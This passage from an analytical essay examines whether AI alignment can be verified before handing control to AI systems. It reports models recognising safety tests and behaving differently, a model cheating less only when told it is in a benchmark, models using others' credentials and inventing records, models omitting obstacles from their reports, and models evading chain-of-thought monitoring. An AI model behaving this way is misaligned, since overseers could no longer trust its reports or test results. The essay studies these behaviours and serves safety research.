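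OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) measured this effect in six models. It compared them in a safety test of whether they heeded warnings with the same models in similar situations in real use. In 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). These rates count only what the models wrote, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

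Surprisingly, all six models behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their behavior seemed to depend on what they thought the test was for. When they guessed correctly that it was about heeding warnings, they succeeded 61% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. Telling a model the purpose of the test made a significant difference, but telling it only that it was in a test did not.

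So recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. This is only moderately reassuring, because a more capable model will probably guess a test's purpose correctly more often. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When the author added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated 7% of the time. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and the author calls it tentative. But a developer who tested both versions only with that sentence included would have concluded that the new one had almost stopped cheating.

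The trend extends beyond two companies. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do. The true rates may also be higher than the published ones. Anthropic conceded in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

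Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real conversations, but OpenAI has found that models notice small inconsistencies even in these tests. Developers can also watch how models behave in real use, or have AI auditors search for bad behaviour. OpenAI's auditors caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records without telling the user. The great advantage of real use is that a model is usually right if it concludes that it isn't being tested. But ordinary work rarely gives a model a realistic chance to take control of anything, the situation pessimists care about most.

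### Systems more capable than the ones people tested

Even if no model ever recognised that it was being tested, people would have tested only the systems they had. Bowkis and colleagues think researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in December that it wants to know how models will behave in "far more situations than we can ever test".

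GPT-5.6 Sol worked equally hard on safety and capabilities research in the paired coding tasks, so anyone who had tested only Sol would have concluded that OpenAI's models generally do. But in its successor, Astra, a gap between the two grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning.

Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried because they understand steel well enough to calculate from smaller loads. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory, but they could measure how accurate their predictions are. Before training each new model, a developer could publish which failures it expects and how common they will be. A long record of accurate predictions would be some evidence that its methods carry over from one generation to the next, at least while the steps between generations stay about the same size.

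### What would change the pessimists' minds

The strictest form of the pessimistic reading can't be refuted before handoff. If a sufficiently capable schemer would pass every test, both optimists and pessimists should expect the systems to pass. The claim could still be true, but good behaviour isn't evidence for it either, so pessimists need other reasons to believe it.

Most pessimists make further claims that people can test now. Wentworth says most of his views about AI depend on how hard it is to check research. Researchers can test this fairly directly by planting errors or having non-experts judge experts, and the sabotage study suggests that he is right so far. Parts of Lermen's argument can also be tested before anyone hands over control. People can measure whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research. They can also test an automated overseer on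 planted errors, though a good result would help only if the overseer didn't recognise the test.

To refute the view that any AI doing top-level science will scheme by default, someone would need a way to detect scheming without relying on the systems' behavior. Methods that search a model's internal workings might provide one if they succeeded on many altered models and on faults that nobody had planted.

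Nate Soares is harder to satisfy. He called Astra's underperformance the kind of surprise that shows "you have no idea what's going on in there", and took it as a sign to back off. By the same reasoning, several generations without such surprises should make him somewhat less worried, though he didn't say how many would be enough. One of Clymer's critics wants a human to gain a deep understanding of intelligence first. A theory that correctly predicted new models' behavior might persuade him, but a longer list of passed tests probably wouldn't.

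### What should make a developer stop

Optimists have the opposite problem, since they can treat almost any fault people find as proof that fault-finding works. A critic who had debated Clymer in 2023 cautioned that his memory might be wrong, but recalled that Clymer had then expected AI with narrow skills to be enough. By 2025 Clymer had reached the same conclusion for very different reasons. The critic joked that an AI that updated its beliefs like that should get a negative reward. Another commenter replied that speeding up research and deferring to AI systems are different goals, and that only the second requires systems as good as humans.

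Clymer says that finding the agents badly misaligned would defeat his plan, and he thinks developers have to rule this out by other means. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's essay, mostly assumes that AIs aren't scheming and that recognising a test doesn't change their behaviour. The newest rates make the second assumption doubtful, so his optimism about what follows a good start is weak evidence of how likely a good start is. He would prefer developers to make a safety case before each increase in capability, but he thinks this is unlikely.

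The clearest reason to stop would be evidence that a system deliberately sabotages alignment research to serve its own aims. Carlsmith would then look for another plan, and a developer should at least stop using that system to build its successor. Astra's behaviour isn't clear evidence of this, because excessive caution may explain it. But developers can nearly always find a harmless explanation afterwards, so they should decide in advance which results would make them stop and how strong the evidence has to be.

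If the optimists are right, each generation of models should describe its own work more honestly than the last. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. One generation doesn't establish a trend, but two or three more like it should persuade an optimist that correction isn't keeping up.

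Justifying a handoff takes more than finding no sabotage. Suppose stopping unnecessarily does a hundredth as much harm as relying on sabotaged research. A developer should then stop whenever it thinks the chance of sabotage is above about 1%. If it starts at 10% and has the work audited as well as the people in Shenoy's study could manage, an audit that finds nothing lowers its estimate only to about 7%. By that standard, today's human audits could not justify a handoff for any developer, even if they all found nothing.
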